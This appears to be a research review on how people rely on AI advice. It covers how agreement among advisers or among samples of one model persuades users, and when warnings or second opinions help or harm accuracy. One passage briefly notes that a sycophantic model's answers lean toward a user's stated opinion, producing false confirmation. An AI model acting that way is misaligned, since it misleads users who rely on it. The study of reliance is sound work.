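For three-to-two splits in the dating task, this is 0.38 = 0.24x + 0.67(1 − x), which makes x about two thirds. The reoffending task gives a similar value, so in both tasks people would have done better to follow even a narrow majority. In the income task, x is only about one third, so people would have done better to keep their own answer. These values could be quite inaccurate, because the averages give each participant equal weight regardless of how many disagreements they had. They suggest that hesitation reduced accuracy in some tasks, but that a bare majority isn't a reliable guide.

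### Evidence or pressure

People may follow a majority because they think it is more likely to be right, which psychologists call informational conformity, or because they want to avoid standing out, which is normative conformity. In the best-known demonstration of conformity, an experiment published by the psychologist Solomon Asch in 1956, participants went along with an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line in about 37% of the trials in which everyone else in the room gave that answer.

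Some participants in the experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba described trusting the majority's judgment or feeling pressure to agree, even though AI programs can't disapprove of anyone. One wrote that after several AIs had presented a different view, "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it." Another felt they "had to go along".

The statistical evidence for social pressure is weak. The researchers correlated people's switch fractions with how pushy and how intelligent they found the AI. Three of the 18 correlations were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. The researchers also gave another 88 people panels of three advisers with human names, faces and a conversational tone. These human-like features had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. Most people probably followed the panels because they took the advisers' agreement as evidence that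 the advice was right.

### Agreement that means nothing

In those panels, unanimous advisers were right more often than divided ones, so people had good reason to follow them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) removed the link between agreement and accuracy to see whether agreement would still persuade people.

In the study, 240 people judged whether the prices of used cars in German online listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 assessed each listing in three separate requests, once from the photos, once from written data such as mileage and age, and once from both. The assessment based on both served as the overall advice. Half of the participants saw only this advice, and the other half also saw the verdicts based on the photos alone and the data alone. Some people in each half also got written explanations.

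Three car experts decided which prices were reasonable. The researchers then chose listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no sign of whether the advice was right, but participants didn't know this and got no feedback that could have shown them.

Showing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%. It also cut rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%, which means that acceptance of wrong advice rose from 58.1% to 64.2%. The value of d′ stayed at about 0.3. All of this came from listings on which the verdicts agreed:

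| Separate verdicts | Shown to the user? | Ac | Aw | d′ | User accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agree | No | 70.8% | 62.5% | 0.23 | 62.5% |
| Agree | Yes | 80.0% | 75.0% | 0.17 | 66.3% |
| Disagree | No | 68.8% | 53.8% | 0.39 | 63.2% |
| Disagree | Yes | 69.4% | 53.3% | 0.42 | 63.7% |

When people saw that the verdicts agreed, they accepted 9 points more of the right advice and 12.5 points more of the wrong advice. When they saw that the verdicts disagreed, they behaved like people who saw only the overall advice. The researchers had instead predicted that showing the verdicts would help most when they conflicted.

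Accuracy still rose by almost 4 points on listings where the verdicts agreed, because participants followed the AI more and it was right more often than they were. If the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time, the same changes in acceptance would have lowered accuracy.

Explanations had a similar effect, raising acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% without significantly changing how often people rejected wrong advice. They also did little to make the conflicts useful, perhaps because each one supported only the verdict it came with and none explained why the photos and the data led to different verdicts.

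The participants had reason to find agreement persuasive. Outside the laboratory, agreement between different kinds of evidence usually makes a conclusion more likely, and nobody told them that these listings were an exception. The experiment shows how strongly agreement persuades people when it is worthless as evidence.

### Why visible conflict had no effect

The two sets of results seem to contradict each other. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, dissent lowered acceptance and agreement didn't raise it. In the car experiment, agreement raised acceptance and conflict had no effect on it.

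One likely reason is that the second opinion on a movie review opposed the AI's final verdict, and no one had settled the disagreement. With the cars, the AI gave an overall verdict after considering both the photos and the data, so people may have assumed that it had already resolved the conflict. In tools where one model compares several answers and then gives its own conclusion, as some commercial multi-model features do, users could likewise see a disagreement and assume the model had resolved it.

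Mishra and colleagues suggest other explanations. The display didn't show people what a conflict meant for the reliability of the advice. The verdicts based on photos also tended to be that the price was reasonable, so people may have taken little notice when those verdicts differed from the data. The researchers didn't record whether people looked at the separate verdicts on each listing, so some may have missed the conflicts.

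Even when people couldn't see that the verdicts conflicted, they rejected wrong advice more often on those listings (46.2%) than on listings where the verdicts agreed (37.5%). Something else about those listings may have looked doubtful. But only eight listings of each kind came with wrong advice, so a few unusual cars could explain the difference.

### Repeated sources and spurious consensus

Agreement is strong evidence only if the sources could easily have made different mistakes. Samples from one model don't meet this condition well, because the model repeats some of its errors across samples.

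Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions. It always gets 60 right, always gets 20 wrong, and guesses at random on the other 20, so it is right 70% of the time. If it answers each question five times, all five answers will agree on about 81 questions: the 80 it always answers the same way and about one of the guesses. The shared answer is right on about 61 of the 81, or 75%. Five independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would be right 99% of the time when they all agreed.

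Experiments with human sources suggest that people don't adjust for this kind of dependence. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, had people read invented news articles about Japan's economy. Four articles predicted that it would keep improving and one predicted that it wouldn't. For one group, the four positive articles each cited a different expert, while for another they all cited the same one. A third group read only one article on each side.

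On a scale of 0 to 100, people were 15 points more confident that the economy would improve when four experts supported the claim than when one article did. When four articles repeated a single expert, they were still 13 points more confident. They had noticed the repetition, because they were good at identifying which experts the articles had cited.

The result held when the researchers replaced the journalists with students, who had no expertise and couldn't have checked the claims. The gains were 12 points for different sources and 11 for a repeated one. It also held when participants had to identify the sources before giving their opinion (14 and 11 points). The gain was slightly larger for the genuine consensus in all three experiments, by an average of 2 points (standard error about 1.7), so any discount for repetition was small.

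In a fourth experiment, half of the participants said beforehand that articles citing different sources would be more believable than articles citing the same one, but even they didn't clearly apply this principle. Their confidence rose by 20 points when the articles agreed and cited different sources, and by 14 points when they agreed but cited the same one. The 6-point difference wasn't significant, but each group had only about 40 people, so they may have discounted the repetition somewhat.

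One experiment had a different result. Its articles were about whether a bear had appeared at a high school, and they quoted students who said they had or hadn't seen it. Four articles quoting different witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while four quoting the same witness raised it by only 4. People evidently recognize that repeating one eyewitness adds little. They apply this idea less readily to forecasts and policy arguments, where each writer might have added some judgment.

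People can gain confidence even from agreement that someone has arranged for them. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009), participants estimated the calories in foods, saw three other people's estimates, and could then revise their own. On half of the trials, they learned that the three estimates were drawn at random from a pool of 100. On the other half, they learned that the three were among the closest in the pool to their own first estimate. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Echo Chamber Confidence* quotes this method.

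Three estimates close to a person's own guess are weak evidence when they were selected from 100, since even a wrong guess will often have a few others near it. Seeing the selected estimates still raised people's confidence, while seeing random ones didn't. People also bet on their final answers more often after seeing selected estimates (58% compared with 42%). Yaniv and colleagues found that final answers were more accurate after random estimates, because the conflicting estimates gave people better information even though they left them less confident.

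A user can produce the same kind of agreement by accident. If a user states an opinion and then asks a sycophantic model again, its answers will lean toward that opinion, and three such answers in a row would feel like confirmation.

### From separate advisers to samples of one model

None of these experiments showed people several randomly sampled answers from one language model. The second opinions on movie reviews all came from people, regardless of how they were labeled. The panels of decision trees were closer to this setup because the trees came from one training method and one set of data, although participants saw them as separate AIs. The car verdicts were closest because they came from one model. However, the model had different information each time and the researchers had set its randomness to the minimum, so conflicts came from the photos and data rather than from chance.

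People probably react to several answers from one model in fairly the same way as they react to several advisers. Calling a second opinion human or AI made no significant difference to reliance, and readers who noticed that news articles shared a source largely ignored it. People are therefore unlikely to pay close attention to whether two answers came from two models or from two samples of one model. The smaller studies of sampled answers fit this, since some participants took agreement among ten GPT-4 answers as proof.

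Following a unanimous panel was often a good choice in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment because the trees made partly different mistakes. Agreement among five samples from one model is weaker evidence, so someone who gives it the same weight will be overconfident. Agreement among models from different companies falls somewhere in between, because these models share some errors.

The bear experiment suggests that it might help to present the samples as one witness questioned five times. A label such as "five answers from the same model" might not be enough, since people discounted a repeated source so little even when they had just identified it themselves. None of these studies tested how people react to such a label on AI answers.

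A rough calculation shows when a display of samples could increase overreliance. Suppose visible agreement raises acceptance of wrong answers by 12.5 points, as in the car experiment, and visible disagreement lowers it by 25 points, about the effect of dissent on movie reviews. If s is the share of wrong answers on which all samples agree, the average change in the wrong-acceptance rate is

12.5 × s − 25 × (1 − s)

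This is zero when s is two thirds. When s is higher, the display makes people accept more wrong answers than they would without it. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, s ranged from 39% to 99% depending on the dataset, so both outcomes are plausible. The two effects come from different tasks and could be larger or smaller for sampled answers. But Tan and colleagues found that s tends to rise as models improve.

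Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, which would remove the persuasive effect of visible agreement. In their own experiment, this would have led to about the same decisions as having no display, since people didn't react to the conflicts. It might work better where dissent does make people cautious. Regular users could still learn that the absence of a warning means the samples agreed, and they might then trust those answers more.

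## What users lose when the model is right

When an AI is usually right, people who reject its advice are mostly rejecting good advice. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected its advice in 30.5% of their decisions, including 20.8% where the advice was correct and 9.7% where it was wrong, so they made about two errors for each one they prevented. They were right about 64% of the time, 11 percentage points less than if they had accepted all the advice.

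A display that makes people more cautious adds rejections of both kinds, so its value depends on how many of each it adds.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a display lowers acceptance of right answers by a percentage points and acceptance of wrong answers by b points. Let q be the share of answers carrying the display that are right. Per 100 such answers, users give up q × a right answers and avoid (1 − q) × b wrong ones. If both mistakes cost the same, the display helps only if

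(1 − q) × b > q × a

which is the same as

q < b / (a + b)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, replacing one-sided explanations with two-sided ones lowered acceptance of right answers by 7.3 points and of wrong ones by 11.6, so the break-even accuracy is about 61%. The slightly different acceptance rates elsewhere in the paper give 64%. If a model is right 80% of the time, the same changes would lead users to accept about 5.8 fewer right answers and 2.3 fewer wrong ones per 100 answers.

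For the passages about Nobel prizes, a conflict lowered the switch fraction by about 24 percentage points when the majority was right and 26 when it was wrong. The harm and benefit to users therefore balance when the majority is right about 52% of the time.

Both figures are illustrative and come from small samples. In the experiment with two-sided explanations, a and b each have a standard error of about 7 points. Moving each by one standard error, in opposite directions, gives a break-even from about 24% to 98%. For the split passages, the same calculation gives roughly 29% to 71%.

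With more than two possible answers, the true break-even is lower, because people who reject a wrong answer may pick another wrong one.

Compared with showing the answer alone, two-sided explanations raised users' acceptance of right answers by about 7 points and lowered their acceptance of wrong ones by about the same amount, so they would help however accurate the model is. But most chatbots already explain their answers, so one-sided explanations are a more realistic baseline.

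A display that raises acceptance of both right and wrong advice helps only when the AI's accuracy is above the break-even. In the used-car experiment, the fullest display, which had separate verdicts and explanations, raised acceptance of right advice by 9.6 points and of wrong advice by 8.4, compared with the overall advice alone. That puts the break-even at about 47%. The AI's accuracy was well above this, so participants' accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9% even though they had become no better at spotting errors.

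### The experiments side by side

The table gives the changes in percentage points. "Switching" marks changes in the switch fraction.

| Study | Comparison | People | AI accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Break-even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | Natural contradiction in an explanation vs. none | 308 | 50% | Not measured | −13.6 | Unknown |
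| Chen and colleagues | Added contradiction vs. none | 604 | 50% | About −23 | About −23 | 50% |
| Nobel prize experiment | Passages split two to one vs. no conflict | 252 in 14 groups | 50% | −24 (switching) | −26 (switching) | 52% |
| *More Isn't Always Better* | Advisers split two to one vs. unanimous | 89 | 70% | −30 (switching) | −35 (switching) | 54% |
| Si and colleagues | Two-sided vs. one-sided explanation | 80 in 5 groups | 78% | −14 | −21 | 60% |
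| Palod and colleagues | Two-sided vs. one-sided explanation | 125 in 5 groups | 50% | −7.3 | −11.6 | 61% |
| Lu and colleagues | Second opinion on every answer vs. none | 428 in 4 groups | 75% | −6.1 | −12.0 | 66% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Agreeing verdicts visible vs. hidden | 240 | 75% | +9.2 | +12.5 | Helps only above 58% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Conflicting verdicts visible vs. hidden | 240 | 75% | About 0 | About 0 | None |

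We have no measurement of *a* for contradictions that a model produces by itself, because none of the right answers in that experiment came with one. If these contradictions make people less likely to accept right answers by as much as wrong ones, the break-even accuracy is 50%. If they don't affect acceptance of right answers, they help at any accuracy. The estimates for added contradictions suggest that the effect is similar for right and wrong answers, but those contradictions were cruder.

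All the cautionary displays with a known break-even stop helping once the AI's accuracy passes a threshold between 50% and 66%, if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. Lu and colleagues anticipated this from their own data, writing that always showing second opinions is more likely to lower people's accuracy when the AI is more accurate. Their AI was 75% accurate, and at that level the break-even rule predicts a loss of about 1.6 points, which fits their finding of no significant change. They also mention the risk that someone could supply misleading second opinions to turn people away from a trustworthy AI.

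### Falling back on one's own answer

The break-evens based on switch fractions leave out everyone who agreed with the AI from the start. To include them, let u be the share of users who would be right on their own. On a question with two possible answers, only 1 − u of users need to switch in order to accept a right answer, and only u need to switch in order to accept a wrong one. Suppose a display lowers both switch fractions by the same amount s. It then helps only if

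(1 − q) × u × s > q × (1 − u) × s

which simplifies to q < u. In other words, a warning that sends people back to their own answers indiscriminately is useful only if those answers are right more often than the model's.

In the Nobel prize experiment, the published counts imply that about 31% of the people who saw a majority answer had started with the right country. If we treat the question as having two possible answers, a becomes about 17 points and b about 8, and the break-even falls from 52% to about 33%. People in *More Isn't Always Better* were right 64% of the time on their own, and the same conversion raises their break-even from 54% to about 68%.

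So the same display can help an expert and harm a beginner. This assumes that users' errors are unrelated to the model's. If both tend to fail on the same hard questions, users' own answers will be worse where the samples disagree, and falling back on those answers will help less.

### When a wrong answer costs more

Accepting a wrong drug dose can be far worse than rejecting a right one and asking a pharmacist. Let r be the cost of accepting a wrong answer divided by the cost of rejecting a right one. The display then helps if

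r > (q × a) / [(1 − q) × b]

The table shows how large r has to be for two pairs of a and b.

| Share of answers that are right (q) | Two-sided explanations (7.3 and 11.6) | Split passages (24 and 26) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| 95% | 12 | 18 |
| 99% | 62 | 91 |

A ratio of 12 isn't extreme. If a user who rejects a right answer loses two minutes to checking, the ratio is 12 when a user who accepts a wrong one loses 24 minutes. Many errors in code or travel plans waste that much time. But the ratio can also be low. Someone who rejects a correct warning that two medicines interact may be hurt as badly as someone who believes a false assurance that they don't. A general chatbot answers both kinds of question, so no single value of r fits it.

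### Warnings on every answer or only on some

For a display that appears on every answer, such as a two-sided explanation, q is the model's overall accuracy. A warning that appears only when samples disagree doesn't change how the other answers look, so q is the accuracy among flagged answers only. This is lower than the overall accuracy if samples disagree more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

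In the earlier illustration, a model with 95% overall accuracy was right on 70% of its flagged answers. On those answers, a warning that affected users as the split passages did would do more good than harm only if a wrong acceptance were at least about 2.2 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. If the warning had the same effect on all the model's answers, a wrong acceptance would have to be at least about 18 times as harmful.

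How much a selective warning gains depends on the detector. If wrong answers are L times as likely as right ones to carry the warning, and p is the model's overall accuracy, the warning helps at equal costs when

p / (1 − p) < L × b / a

In the illustration, L was 8. If the warning had the same effect as the split passages, it would do more good than harm for models with up to about 90% overall accuracy, compared with 52% if it were shown on every answer. A weaker detector, such as GPT-4o's own disagreement on short factual questions, with an L of about 1.8, would raise that limit to only about 66%.

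The movie-review data allow a rough check with real second opinions. When the most agreeable peers disagreed with the AI, it was right 57% of the time. Their dissent lowered acceptance of its right verdicts by about 20 points and of its wrong ones by about 24. With those effects, dissent reduces accuracy if the AI is right more than 55% of the time, so showing only the dissenting opinions would have lowered accuracy on those reviews very slightly. It would still have been better than showing all the opinions. This assumes that people react to dissent the same way when they never see agreement.

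### Three ways to use disagreement

An interface can show several samples every time, show them only when they disagree, or respond to disagreement in another way, such as sending the user to a source or withholding the answer.

For every 1,000 answers from the model in the illustration, its samples disagree on 47.5 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and agree on 902.5 right answers and 30 wrong ones. The table shows estimates of how many more or fewer answers users would accept under each policy. Users' reactions to disagreement are taken from the movie-review experiment. Their reactions to agreement are taken from either that experiment, where agreement slightly lowered acceptance, or the used-car experiment, where agreement raised it.

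| Policy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always show samples (agreement lowers acceptance) | −46 | −7 |
| Always show samples (agreement raises acceptance) | +74 | −1 |
| Show samples only when they disagree | −10 | −5 |
| Add sources when samples disagree | +3 | −2 |
| Withhold the answer when samples disagree | −41 | −16 |

The result of always showing samples depends almost entirely on how people react to agreement, because they would see it on about 93% of answers. Nearly all of the gain in the second row, which looks best, comes from persuading people to accept answers from a very accurate model. Only one wrong acceptance is prevented, and the extra trust would not be justified with a less accurate model.

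Showing samples only when they disagree does less harm by comparison. Users lose about two right answers for each wrong one they avoid, so it is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is at least twice as bad as losing a right one. People might respond better to a warning that included information about the conflict. Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining why the sources of evidence disagree and what this means for the reliability of the advice. Lu and colleagues suggest showing the majority view of several second advisers, because a single adviser picked at random will more often object to a right answer, and using the model's confidence to decide when to show a second opinion. None of these suggestions has been tested yet.

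Letting users decide when to see a second opinion is another selective policy. In the movie-review experiment that tested it, the option didn't improve accuracy overall, though some people who used it did better. On average, those who used it had less education and less programming knowledge than those who didn't.

Source checks are the only policy in the table that improves both numbers without relying on the persuasive effect of agreement. The estimates come from Kim and colleagues' experiment, where adding sources to a bare answer raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The numbers are small because most participants never opened a source. Those who did accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, compared with 73% and about 80% for responses without sources. If the warning got everyone to open a source and they all benefited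 this much, users would accept about 4 more right answers and 3.5 fewer wrong ones. That is optimistic, because the people who chose to click were probably already more careful, and the sources were unusually good.

Checking answers only when the samples disagree mainly saves time. Participants who opened sources spent 2.11 minutes on a question, while those who had sources but didn't open them spent 1.08. At about an extra minute each, checking the 67.5 flagged answers would take about 70 minutes, and checking all 1,000 would take about 17 hours. On the same optimistic assumptions, an hour of checking would prevent about three wrong acceptances if users spent it on flagged answers, and about half of one if they spread it over all answers. But checking every answer would catch more errors in total, including some of the 30 on which the samples agree.

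Withholding flagged answers prevents the most acceptances of wrong answers, but 70% of the withheld answers are right. The answers that remain are about 97% right instead of 95%. The estimate assumes that people would otherwise have accepted 87% of right answers and 79% of wrong ones, as in the movie-review experiment without second opinions. It also leaves out what happens after an answer is withheld, when people have to spend a few minutes looking it up or, if they can't easily do that, guess. None of the experiments in the comparison of studies tested a model that declined to answer, so they don't show how often people would guess.

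### Reading time

Time is the best-measured loss. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to a bare answer raised the average time per question from 1.05 to 1.24 minutes when the answer was right and from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes when it was wrong. The increase was larger for wrong answers, where extra time is more useful, perhaps because some people found that a source contradicted the answer and stopped to work out which to believe. In the experiment with added contradictions, people spent about 20 seconds longer on an inconsistent response than on a consistent one but were no more accurate.

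Participants in Si and colleagues' study spent about a minute and a half longer per claim with search results than with one-sided explanations. Their accuracy was 19 points higher when ChatGPT was wrong and 8 points lower when it was right, so the gains and losses would cancel out with a model that is right 70% of the time. With a model that is right 60% of the time, search results would add 0.4 × 19 − 0.6 × 8 = 2.8 correct judgments per 100 claims, or one for every 36 claims, which would take about 54 minutes of extra reading. At ChatGPT's actual accuracy of 78%, the extra reading would not produce a net gain.

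Second opinions slowed people down in the first movie-review experiment, but the effect was significant only when the opinions came from peers who often disagreed with the AI. The increase in decision time was small, and most participants were skimming anyway. When people could choose whether to see a second opinion, decision time didn't rise.

### Computation

Showing samples only when they disagree saves reading time but not computation, because the system has to generate and compare them either way. Ten samples take about ten times as much text generation as one, and each sample takes a lot of computation if the model reasons at length before answering. Checking every pair of ten answers adds 45 comparisons. The system can generate the samples at the same time, so users needn't wait ten times as long, but it can't show the warning until enough of them have finished.

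A system could avoid most of the extra sampling by drawing two samples first and drawing eight more only if those two disagree. If they agree on 90% of questions, the average is 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.8 samples per question instead of 10. However, the system would miss any disagreement that would have appeared only in later samples.

The user experiments didn't measure computation, and most of them used AI responses prepared in advance. Lu and colleagues note only in general terms that human second opinions cost money and that extra AI models need training and maintenance. They conclude that whether to use either should depend on the stakes of each case.

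### Satisfaction

Some of the displays that made people more careful also pleased them less. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were least likely to accept wrong answers when the response gave sources without an explanation. But when the answer was right, they rated how well these responses justified it at 4.45 out of 7, compared with 5.99 when the response also had an explanation. With sources alone, they wanted to ask a follow-up question after 34% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones, compared with 13% and 26% when there was also an explanation. A company that treats follow-up questions as a sign of an unsatisfying answer would probably add the explanation, even though it raised acceptance of wrong answers by almost 9 percentage points.

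Users lose less with two-sided explanations than with full reasoning traces. Participants in the experiment by Palod and colleagues rated 72% of two-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 83% of one-sided explanations and 57% of full reasoning traces.

Disagreement among advisers mostly affects how sure people feel. In the income task of *More Isn't Always Better*, average confidence rose from 3.90 to 4.41 on a scale of 0 to 6 after three advisers agreed, and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 after they split. One participant in another task wrote that the advisers sometimes disagreed, "and it confused me." Yet people found panels of three or five about as useful as a single adviser. In the income task, people with three advisers felt less ownership of their decisions, rating it 3.14 out of 6, compared with 3.87 for people with one adviser and 4.21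 for people with five.

Seeing dissent doesn't always make people less confident. In the first movie-review experiment, people who saw second opinions from the peers who most often disagreed with the AI were more confident in their correct decisions than people who saw none. The two groups did not differ significantly in their confidence in incorrect decisions.
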